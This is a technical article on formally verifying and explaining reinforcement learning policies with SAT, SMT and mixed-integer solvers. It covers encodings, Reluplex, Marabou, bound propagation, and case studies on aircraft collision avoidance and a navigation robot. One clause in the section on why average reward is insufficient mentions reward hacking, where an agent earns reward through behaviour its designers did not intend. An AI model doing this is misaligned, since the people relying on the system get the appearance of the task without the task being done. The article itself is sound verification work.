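# Formal verification and SAT-based explanation of reinforcement learning policies

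## Trained control policies and what a solver can be asked about them

Formal verification of reinforcement learning policies uses automated reasoning tools to prove that a trained controller never takes a certain unwanted action, or to find a situation in which it does. The controller is usually a neural network, and engineers cannot tell how it will behave by inspecting its weights. A verification tool represents the network as a set of arithmetic constraints and searches for an input that violates a stated requirement. Researchers have applied this approach to aircraft collision avoidance, video streaming, cloud scheduling and Internet congestion control. Some have reused the searches to explain individual decisions.

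### States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes a state, usually a list of numbers describing its surroundings, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over the long run.

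One of the test systems in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) is Pensieve, a video-streaming controller. Its state includes how much video is waiting in the viewer's buffer and how long the most recent segments, each a few seconds of video, took to download. Its action is the resolution of the next segment. The reward rises with picture quality and falls when playback stalls or the resolution fluctuates.

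The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent tries to maximise the expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much.

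A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. A table can hold the policy for a very small problem, but chess has around 10¹²⁰ states (Landers and Doryab, 2023, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*), and most robots need a continuous state space, which no table can list. Deep reinforcement learning therefore stores what the agent has learned in a neural network, which generalises from the states in its training to others. When the actions are discrete, such as a choice among a few resolutions, the network typically outputs a score for each action and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. Some networks output a probability for each action instead. When the actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, the network outputs the command directly.

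### Why a good average reward is not enough

Developers commonly judge a policy by its average return over many simulated runs. This average converges quickly, and a rare disaster barely changes it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a policy fails less often than once in 1/ε episodes. In their example, a car maker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles would have to drive at least 100 million test miles before it knew whether the car was worth releasing.

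Their experiments show that the problem appears well short of that scale. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, using about 300,000 episodes. The median trained agent still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing for another 300,000 episodes, as many as in training, would have more than a one in twenty chance of finding no falls, and evaluations are often far shorter. Of 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, 36 never failed in random testing, so the test could not rank those 36.

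Learned policies can still fail despite good scores. *BlinkMimic* (2026), which describes a fast way to train a humanoid robot to copy recorded movements, reports that a few clips still fail at a few places after the mean return reaches its target. Failure counts from training are a poor guide to those places, because the policy is noisy and randomised in training but not in deployment. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) lists other problems: poor generalisation to unfamiliar settings, vulnerability to adversarial inputs, and reward hacking, in which the agent earns reward through behaviour its designers never intended.

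One response is to search harder for failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the agent and used it to pick difficult starting positions. This method found a fall in a median of 33 episodes, compared with about 110,000 for random testing, but it assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. Manganaris and colleagues classify the search for violating inputs as falsification, which is good at exposing bugs but, when it finds none, doesn't give the guarantee that verification tries to provide.

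### The verification query

Kazak and colleagues describe a verification query as three things: a neural network N, a condition P on its input, and a condition Q on its output. The solver has to settle whether

there exists an input x such that P(x) holds and Q(N(x)) holds.

By convention, Q describes the unwanted output. For example, the engineers behind a streaming service might require that the controller not drop to standard definition if every recent segment was in high definition and arrived quickly. P then restricts the inputs to those in which all recent segments were in high definition and each took, say, under a second to download. Q is the statement that the network's preferred action is standard definition.

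If such an input exists, the solver returns SAT (satisfiable) along with the input. This counterexample consists of a specific buffer level and list of download times, which an engineer can feed to the network to see the requirement fail. If no such input exists, the result is UNSAT, and the requirement holds for every input that meets P. Because download times are real numbers, infinitely many inputs meet P, and simulation cannot test them all.

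The labels can be confusing because SAT sounds like a good result but is a bad one here. Authors also define the output condition differently. Landers and Doryab define it as the set of wanted outputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines it as the set of unsafe outputs, but its worked example uses the safe ones. A robot with an obstacle straight ahead must not drive forward, and the survey gives the condition as "left or right scores higher than forward". Under the survey's own definition, the condition should be that forward scores at least as high as both alternatives.

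Both answers apply only to the query. An UNSAT result for fast connections doesn't cover slow ones, and it is only as useful as the requirement someone wrote. A SAT result shows that a bad input exists, but not whether that input ever occurs in operation, or whether it is isolated or part of a large failing region. A fault in the network is also not always a fault in the product. Kazak and colleagues warn that some of the systems they examined include hand-written checks that override the network when it misbehaves.

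A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound. Practical tools that are sound but incomplete gain speed by replacing the network's exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set contains no unwanted output, the proof is valid. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the approximation may have added an output that the network cannot produce. Complete tools avoid this problem, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, so they may take too long to be practical.

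### What "SAT-based" means

A SAT solver, named for Boolean satisfiability, takes a formula of true-or-false variables joined by *and*, *or* and *not*, and looks for an assignment that makes the whole formula true. An ordinary policy network calculates with real numbers, so analyzing one also requires a way to handle arithmetic.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver accepts logical formulas that can include arithmetic statements such as 2x + 8y ≤ 5. In the standard design, which *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) builds on, a SAT engine chooses among the either/or alternatives in the formula, and a second component checks whether the arithmetic that follows from those choices is consistent. In a policy network, most of these alternatives come from the ReLU, the function max(0, x) that many networks apply at each hidden unit. The unit either passes its input on unchanged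 or outputs zero.

Mixed-integer solvers come from optimisation. They work on linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record which of its two alternatives a ReLU is in. The constraints look different from an SMT formula and the search runs differently, but both kinds of solver check whether any assignment of values satisfies all the constraints together. The term "SAT-based" is therefore used loosely to cover both. Marzari and colleagues define SAT-based verification as checking whether such an assignment exists, and the work they include under it uses both SMT and mixed-integer methods.

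### Three questions that are easy to run together

Someone who distrusts a trained policy might ask whether a given decision is acceptable, whether a run can end in failure, or why the policy chose a particular action. A solver can directly answer only one of these questions.

**Is this decision acceptable?** This query covers one evaluation of the network over a range of inputs and does not model what the environment does next. Such checks are called single-step or step-wise verification, and Marzari and colleagues consider them the most mature class of tools for reinforcement learning.

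A policy's action helps determine its next input, so errors can build up over a run. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy may be robust at every single step and still become unsafe over a long horizon. A run can also succeed despite a poor decision. For example, one needless segment in standard definition does not ruin a film. Checking whole runs, which is called multi-step verification, requires a description of the environment. Kazak and colleagues write E(x) for the set of states that can follow state x in one step. They then look for a sequence x₁, …, x_k that begins in a permitted starting state, contains a bad state, and has each later state in E of the one before. An UNSAT answer means that, *according to the model*, no failure occurs within k states. The check misses failures that need a longer sequence or depend on something the model leaves out.

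Landers and Doryab observe that checking t consecutive decisions of a network with n nodes is in effect like checking one network with t × n nodes, which raises the worst-case complexity from 2ⁿ to 2^(t·n). Many environments are also random, and there it may be more useful to ask how probable a failure is, since almost any failure is possible with enough bad luck.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) treats explaining why a policy chose an action as a separate task from checking the policy. Following practice in the car and aviation industries, it distinguishes certification, in which a manufacturer shows before release that a product meets its requirements, from explanation, which investigators need whenever the product does something unexpected during its life. A counterexample is of little help to investigators because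 it shows that the streaming controller picks standard definition for a certain input, but not whether the buffer level or the download times were responsible.

Solver queries can still answer part of the "why". A solver can hold the buffer level at its present value, let the download times vary, and search for an input that changes the decision. If the answer is UNSAT, no such input exists, so the buffer level alone was enough to force the decision and is called an abductive explanation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) extends this idea from single classifications to sequences of decisions, and describes existing methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents as heuristic, with no formal guarantee of correctness. Even a proved explanation is narrower than the everyday sense of "why", because it identifies inputs that suffice for the action but not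 what in the training led the network to respond to them.

### A short history

In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) write that SMT solvers had until recently handled only neural networks with fewer than ten neurons. Katz and colleagues reported that dedicated tools were limited to a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. In 2017 their own solver, Reluplex, handled networks with 300 ReLU units from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Two years later Kazak and colleagues built Verily, to their knowledge the first tool for formally verifying deep reinforcement learning. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues followed with whiRL, described in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) used whiRL 2.0 to prove properties that earlier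 methods could not. By 2026 the literature was scattered, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini sorted it by whether a method is formal or probabilistic, whether it covers one decision or a whole run, and how strong a guarantee it gives. They could compare single-decision tools on shared benchmarks but found no standard benchmarks for whole runs.

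## Turning a policy into constraints on states and actions

A policy network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and maximums. To encode it for a solver, an engineer gives each intermediate value a name and writes down how the values depend on one another. A toy braking controller is small enough to work through by hand. It observes the distance d to an obstacle and its own speed v, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes two scores:

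```
brake = 2·max(0, v − d)
go    = 0.3 + max(0, d − v)
```

The car goes only if the go score is strictly higher. On a tie it brakes.

### Bounds, sums and ReLUs

The encoding starts with P, the condition on the state. Suppose the car must not go when an obstacle is close and its speed is high. An engineer has to put numbers on "close" and "high", say 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.2 and 0.5 ≤ v ≤ 1. Requirements for real controllers are similar. Katz and colleagues verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and one of their requirements applies when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in. They define this as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft itself and 960 for the intruder.

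P can also include linear inequalities that relate state variables to each other, such as v ≥ d + 0.2. If P allows separate ranges, such as an intruder well to the left or well to the right, the engineer can run one query for each. Variables with only a few possible values can stay out of the constraints. The collision-avoidance system has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which leaves five continuous inputs per query.

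The next constraints encode each hidden unit's weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The weights are fixed after training, so each sum is a linear equation. The braking controller has two such equations, z₁ = v − d and z₂ = d − v.

The ReLU is the only part that is not linear, and it consists of two linear cases. If z is the sum that enters the unit and h is the value that leaves it, then either z ≥ 0 and h = z (the unit is active), or z ≤ 0 and h = 0 (it is inactive). The complete query is:

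```
0 ≤ d ≤ 0.2,   0.5 ≤ v ≤ 1              (P)
z₁ = v − d,    z₂ = d − v               (weighted sums)
h₁ = max(0, z₁),   h₂ = max(0, z₂)      (ReLUs)
brake = 2·h₁,  go = 0.3 + h₂            (outputs)
go > brake                              (Q)
```

In this region v − d is at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the first unit is always active, the second is always inactive, and no either/or choice remains. The brake score is at least 0.6 and the go score is exactly 0.3, so no state satisfies all the constraints and the answer is UNSAT. If the engineer widens the distance range to 0.4, the bounds still determine which ReLU is active, but the answer becomes SAT because at d = 0.4 and v = 0.5, braking scores 0.2 and going scores 0.3.

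| Region | v − d | Brake score | Go score | ReLUs the bounds settle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d in [0, 0.2], v in [0.5, 1] | 0.3 to 1 | 0.6 to 2 | 0.3 | both | UNSAT |
| d in [0, 0.4], v in [0.5, 1] | 0.1 to 1 | 0.2 to 2 | 0.3 | both | SAT |
| d in [0, 1], v in [0, 1] | −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.3 to 1.3 | neither | SAT |

The SAT result for the whole unit square shows only that "never go" is a bad requirement for that region, because a slow car far from any obstacle should go.

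The answer changes just past d = 0.35. At exactly d = 0.35 and v = 0.5, both scores are 0.3, and the car brakes because of its tie rule. Some solvers accept only ≤ and ≥, so the engineer would have to write Q as go ≥ brake, and the solver could return this tie as a counterexample. The looser condition cannot hide a real violation, because if it is UNSAT, the strict one is too. Every counterexample is still worth running through the policy to check that it is not just a tie.

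A query about several decisions in a row repeats the list once per step and adds constraints that link the steps.

### Writing down the unwanted action

For a continuous action, Q is a range. Aurora, an Internet congestion controller that Amir and colleagues analysed, outputs a value that determines whether a sender raises, holds or lowers its rate. One requirement is that Aurora should not lower the rate when no packets are being lost and delays are close to their minimum, so Q is the set of outputs that lower it. If a steering command must stay between −5 and 5 degrees, Q has two parts, the outputs below −5 and those above 5, and the requirement holds only if the solver returns UNSAT for both.

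For discrete actions, Q compares the actions' scores. Suppose a policy chooses among k actions and must not choose action i. The policy chooses i only if i scores higher than every other action, so Q consists of k − 1 inequalities joined by "and", one for each other action. If the policy *must* choose i, the requirement fails when any other action scores higher than i, so Q consists of k − 1 inequalities joined by "or".

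Katz and colleagues used both forms, but with the inequalities reversed, because in their networks the best advisory has the lowest score. One requirement is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, so Q holds when that advisory's score is no higher than any of the other four. Another is that the network should advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, so Q holds when at least one other advisory scores as low as the strong right turn or lower.

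Some networks end in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities without changing their order. The encoding can omit the softmax and use the scores directly if the policy always takes the most probable action, but not if it samples its action from the probabilities.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, build the output condition into the network instead. They add layers that combine the outputs into a single number, which is positive whenever the required property holds, and then look for its minimum over P. For the braking controller, the number is brake − go. Its minimum is 0.3 on the first region in the table and −0.1 on the second, so this version also shows by how much the requirement holds or fails.

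If Q describes the wanted outputs instead of the unwanted ones, as in Marzari and colleagues' navigation example, the solver's answers mean the opposite of what they should. The same mistake in the braking example would make Q "brake ≥ go". On the first region the solver would return SAT, and the supposed counterexample would be a state in which the car correctly brakes. For a controller that always chose "go", the solver would return UNSAT, and the engineer would record the controller as proved safe.

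### One binary variable for each ReLU

A mixed-integer solver needs the two cases of a ReLU in the form of inequalities. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, assume that the incoming sum z lies between known bounds l and u, with l below zero and u above it. They add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

```
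h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·δ
h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)
```

If δ = 1, the unit is active: the last line becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. If δ = 0, the unit is inactive: the third line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. In each case the remaining upper limit on h has no effect, because z stays between l and u.

This encoding varies between papers. Huang and colleagues reproduce a version in which the binary variable is 1 when the unit is *inactive*. When Katz and colleagues tried a commercial mixed-integer solver for comparison, they gave each ReLU two binary variables and used one very large constant M instead of l and u.

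The constants must be large enough never to restrict the network but otherwise as small as possible, according to *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), a study of power-system networks. On the unit square, z₁ runs from −1 to 1. Setting u to 0.5 would exclude every state in which v exceeds d by more than 0.5, so an UNSAT answer would no longer cover those states.

Constants that are too large slow the search, although the encoding remains correct. A mixed-integer solver normally begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. When z₁ = 0, the true value of h₁ is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow it to reach 0.5 with l = −1 and u = 1, and 500 with l = −1,000 and u = 1,000. With the larger constants, the solver can rule out almost nothing until it fixes δ. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network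 Controllers* (2020) uses the same encoding for controllers and also notes that tight bounds let the solver discard more branches.

Tight bounds can also remove the binary variable. If l is at least zero, the unit is always active and h = z is enough. If u is at most zero, h = 0 is enough. The braking controller needs no binary variables on the first two regions in the table, but it needs two on the unit square.

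Tjeng and colleagues first compute bounds with a fast method, then spend more time tightening them only for units that could still be either active or inactive, because tighter bounds do not improve the encoding once a unit's state is known. They also compute bounds only for the inputs that the query allows. Without this restriction, the average number of nodes in the solver's search tree rose from about 2 to about 650 in a test on a handwritten-digit classifier.

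### Binarised networks and pure Boolean SAT

A binarised network can be encoded without real arithmetic because its weights and hidden values are all +1 or −1. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, and its output depends only on how many of the products are +1. For example, suppose a unit has weights +1, −1 and +1 and outputs +1 when its weighted sum is at least zero. The sum reaches zero or more only if at least two of the three products are +1. If "true" stands for +1, the output y is true exactly when at least two of x₁, not x₂, and x₃ are true.

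This is a cardinality constraint, and it can be written as six short clauses. Each of the three pairs of statements gives two clauses, such as "if x₁ and not x₂, then y" and "if y, then x₁ or not x₂". Once every unit, P and Q are written as clauses, an ordinary SAT solver can search for a counterexample.

Listing every combination is impractical for a unit with hundreds of inputs. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) adds extra Boolean variables to keep a running count. Each one means "at least p of the first j statements are true", and its value follows from the counts one step earlier. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) instead uses a small sorting circuit. The circuit moves the true values to the front, so at least c statements are true exactly when position c is true. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized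 Neural Networks* (2020) describes a third option, which is to leave the count as a pair of inequalities over Boolean variables and use a solver that accepts them.

Control policies are difficult to encode purely in SAT because of their inputs. *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification* (2022) uses binarised networks to estimate the value of each action, and notes that the pure SAT reduction works only if the inputs and outputs are binary too. Distance and speed are not binary, so the paper uses a mixed-integer solver. An engineer could instead round every sensor reading to a fixed number of bits, but the proof would then apply only to a controller that rounds its readings in the same way.

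### Case splitting with linear programming

Once every ReLU in an ordinary network is assigned one of its two cases, all the constraints are linear. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, can then determine whether they have a solution. But the 300 ReLUs in each collision-avoidance network give 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, explains that a plain SMT solver may try all of them, calling simplex each time.

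Reluplex puts off these choices. It ignores the ReLUs at first and looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If there are none, the answer is UNSAT. Otherwise it picks a ReLU whose output does not equal max(0, input), repairs it, and then repairs any linear constraint that the change has broken.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes one input x and outputs the sum of two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

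1. All values start at 0, so the output is too low. Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is a sum, so something has to make up the difference. Reluplex raises the first hidden unit's outgoing value to 0.5.
3. That unit's incoming value is still 0, which does not match. Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well.
4. The incoming value equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's incoming value is −x, so it becomes −0.5.
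5. The second unit's outgoing value is 0, which is correct for −0.5. Everything now agrees, and the answer is SAT with x = 0.5.

Reluplex found this answer without splitting any ReLUs. Repairs can also cycle, so in their experiments Katz and colleagues split a ReLU into its two cases after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the bounds on other units. They often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the rest. The solver can also save work when bounds conflict by undoing several splits at once. For example, if a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but the fifth caused it, the solver can undo the last three immediately.

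Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a different default procedure. It adds up how far each ReLU's assigned output is from the value its input requires, then tries to reduce the total to zero. If this fails, it splits the ReLU with the largest effect on the total into cases, and it recomputes the bounds for each new combination of cases. For tanh and sigmoid, which are not piecewise linear, Marabou uses linear approximations and refines them where they are too loose. Engineers rarely have to write out the constraints, since a few lines of Python can load a network file and add conditions on its inputs and outputs.

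An UNSAT answer can be wrong if the solver's arithmetic is inexact. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Huang and colleagues cite a report that Reluplex gave several false results, possibly because of rounding.

Marabou can produce a certificate for an UNSAT answer, and its own built-in checker then goes through it. For each combination of cases that the search closed off, the certificate shows how to combine the linear equations into one that the bounds contradict. In the braking example, with the first ReLU active and the second inactive, the equations combine to

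go − brake = 0.3 − 2v + 2d.

With v at least 0.5 and d at most 0.2, the right-hand side is at most −0.3, so the go score cannot be higher. Anyone can check this without knowing how the solver searched. As of the 2024 version, certificates did not work with some features, including parallel solving, and a formally verified checker was still in development.

### Interval and linear bound propagation

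Bounds are sometimes enough to answer a query without any search. The simplest method for computing them, interval propagation, passes the range of each input through the network one layer at a time. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it takes the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. For the highest value, it does the opposite. At a ReLU, it replaces any negative end of the range with zero. The ranges in the table come from this method.

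Interval propagation is fast, but it doesn't track how values depend on each other. On the unit square, h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 1, so interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2 for their sum. The sum never exceeds 1, because at least one of them is always 0.

Linear bound propagation keeps more of this information because it bounds each value by linear functions of the inputs instead of by two fixed numbers. The sums z₁ = v − d and z₂ = d − v then add to exactly 0, whereas intervals would only place their total between −2 and 2.

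A ReLU that could be in either case needs an approximation. Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises, so a straight line from its value at l to its value at u lies on or above it everywhere in between:

h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l).

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this line encloses a triangle. On the unit square, it gives h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. Since z₁ + z₂ = 0, the sum h₁ + h₂ is at most 1, which is its true maximum. Bunel and colleagues note that Reluplex uses a looser approximation, replacing the sloping line with the flat limit h ≤ u. Here, that would give a bound of 2.

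CROWN, the best-known method of this family, sets the upper and lower linear functions separately and also handles curved functions such as tanh. Wu and colleagues made this type of analysis the default in Marabou.

### When the bounds overlap Q

Bound propagation may overestimate the set of possible outputs, so it proves a requirement only if the estimated set does not overlap Q. If the set partly overlaps Q, the result is inconclusive. If the set lies inside Q, every input in P violates the requirement. For example, when d is between 0.6 and 1 and v is between 0 and 0.5, the brake score is 0 and the go score is at least 0.4, so the car goes in all these states.

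Marzari and colleagues define a violation in the bound-based setting as the whole set lying inside Q. This is not equivalent to finding a single violating input, though they present it as an alternative to searching for one. On the second braking region, brake − go ranges from −0.1 to 1.7, and only the negative values belong to Q. Under the survey's definition, there is no violation, even though the car goes at d = 0.4 and v = 0.5. A tool that treated "no violation" as a proof of safety would approve an unsafe controller.

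### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the solver can split the problem into smaller pieces and compute new bounds for each. Suppose the car must never go when its speed exceeds the distance by at least 0.2, so P is v ≥ d + 0.2 on the unit square. The requirement holds because the brake score is at least 0.4 and the go score is 0.3.

Plain intervals cannot show this directly because they bound d between 0 and 0.8 and v between 0.2 and 1 without capturing how the two are related. From those ranges alone, v − d could be as low as −0.6. Splitting the range of d in half gives a tighter bound. In the upper half, d is at least 0.4, so v is at least 0.6 and v − d cannot fall below −0.2. The lower half gives the same limit.

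After four rounds of halving there are 16 strips, each 0.05 wide. Within every strip v − d is at least 0.15, so the brake score is at least 0.3. The go score is exactly 0.3 and the car brakes on a tie, so the requirement holds. A linear program that includes v ≥ d + 0.2 would find the minimum of v − d in one step. This trade-off between fast bounds on many pieces and slower bounds on a few is common in solvers.

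In the general procedure described by Bunel and colleagues, the solver keeps a list of unfinished pieces. For each one, it computes a lower bound on the margin, which here is brake − go, and tries some actual inputs. If the lower bound is above zero, the piece contains no counterexample and the solver discards it. If an actual input gives a negative margin, the solver has found a counterexample and stops. Otherwise, it splits the piece again.

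Branch and bound can split either the range of an input or the two cases of a ReLU. Narrowing an input's range tightens the bounds in every layer, which suits policies with few state variables. One of Marabou's parallel modes splits inputs by default for networks with up to ten of them. Images have far too many inputs for this to work well. For networks with image inputs, Bunel and colleagues developed a method that chooses which ReLU to split using a quick estimate of how much each split would raise the lower bound. They also show that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound that splits ReLUs and uses a loose approximation to discard pieces.

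Splitting ReLUs eventually settles every query, because only linear programs remain once every ReLU has been split. However, the number of subproblems can grow exponentially.

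## Case studies that check single decisions

The best-known case study of queries about single decisions is on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The most thorough one for policies learned by trial and error is on a small wheeled robot.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which issues turn advisories to an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft is near. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

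Engineers first computed a large table of scores by solving a Markov decision process, then trained these networks to reproduce the table rather than to learn by trial and error. The table needs over 2 gigabytes of memory, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, while the 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. Kuper and colleagues add that the developers chose many small networks over one large one because of hardware limits, and that this choice also happened to make verification easier.

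Testers had previously certified such systems partly by running 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten requirements, some of which apply to nearly all the networks and others to just one. Each network has 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers.

| Requirement | Networks | Answers | Total time for answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
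| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 UNSAT, 35 SAT | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 UNSAT | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 UNSAT | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | UNSAT | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 50 hours |
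| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | SAT | 11 hours |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": strong left | 1 | UNSAT | 28 hours |
| Far-away intruder, checked on a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 5.5 hours |

Of these 171 combinations of a network and a requirement, Reluplex proved 130, found a counterexample for 36 and ran out of time on 5. Larger input regions tended to take longer. The third requirement covers a band of distances only 300 feet wide and took about 11 minutes per network, while the sixth covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and took two days. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to an input could alter the advisory. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds when each value could change by 0.01 and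 about four hours when it could change by 0.1.

These times are now mainly of historical interest, although Marzari and colleagues still used the first requirement as a benchmark in their 2026 comparison of solvers.

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated the second requirement, and Katz and colleagues later judged these acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. The remaining counterexample, which violated the eighth requirement, was a real fault because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

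### Choosing among 780 robot policies

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used a solver to choose among policies that all looked good in training. Their robot, a Turtlebot 3 less than 20 centimetres in each dimension, has to reach a target without a map. Seven laser sensors, 30 degrees apart, measure the distance to the nearest obstacle up to one metre away. The policy also receives the distance and angle to the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 units and can move the robot forward 5 centimetres or turn it 30 degrees left or right. Earlier work on the same robot used 64 units per layer and five actions. Amir and colleagues reduced both to make verification easier and report similar performance.

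The reward at each step was three times the reduction in distance to the target, minus 0.001 to discourage long routes. Reaching the target earned an extra 1 and a collision cost 1. They trained policies in simulation with three algorithms:

- DDQN learns a value for each action and picks the highest.
- Reinforce adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly.
- PPO also adjusts the probabilities, but it uses a second network to estimate values and limits how far each update can change the policy.

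Amir and colleagues ran each algorithm from 52 random seeds and saved five versions of the policy from each run, for a total of 780 policies. Every policy had succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes. For verification, the team treated the Reinforce and PPO policies as if they always took their most probable action.

**Collisions.** Three requirements cover obstacles straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right. For an obstacle straight ahead, P requires it to be between 0.135 and 0.185 metres from the central sensor and every other sensor to read at least 0.2 metres, which leaves the robot room to turn. The target is at least 0.2 metres away, at any angle. Q holds when "forward" scores higher than both turns. A robot that moves forward here will collide within two steps.

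**Loops.** The other three requirements concern a robot that turns on the spot forever, either alternating between right and left or turning the same way through a full circle. These are small multi-step checks, covering 2 consecutive decisions for the alternation and 12 for the full circle. They need no map because the angle between sensors equals the turning angle. When the robot turns right, each sensor reading moves one place to the left and only one new reading appears at the edge. After a full circle the robot is back in its starting state, and because the policy always makes the same choice in the same state, the robot repeats the circle indefinitely.

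Amir and colleagues ran all 4,680 queries in Marabou with a limit of 12 hours each. The collision queries usually finished within seconds, the two-step queries within minutes and the 12-step queries within a few hours. The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 per algorithm, that violated each requirement.

| Requirement | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
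| Obstacle ahead and to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Obstacle ahead and to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circle to the left | 56 (127 without an answer) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| Full circle to the right | 56 (143 without an answer) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision requirement, and 778 violated at least one of the six requirements. The two that violated none were both trained with PPO. Sometimes a policy met a full-circle requirement at one stage of training but violated it at a later stage. The team counted 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO.

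Amir and colleagues counted a collision decision as a violation only if the score for "forward" exceeded every other action's score by a set margin. Because the three algorithms produce scores on different scales, the team set a separate margin for each, at the 75th percentile of the gap between the best and second-best scores in ordinary driving. Three out of four ordinary decisions therefore have a gap smaller than the margin. A policy could pass all three collision requirements and still drive into an obstacle by choosing "forward" by less than the margin. The true number of faulty policies may be higher than 752, and even the two remaining policies are not proved free of collisions.

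**Over-cautious paths.** A policy that stays far from every obstacle may take long detours or fail to reach a target close to a wall. The team asked whether the policy could ever move forward with an obstacle at a given distance ahead, and used binary search to narrow the distance to the nearest centimetre. In these queries Q describes a wanted action, so UNSAT is the bad result and means that the policy never moves forward in that situation. One of the two surviving policies could move forward with an obstacle slightly over 0.42 metres away, while the other needed 0.88 metres.

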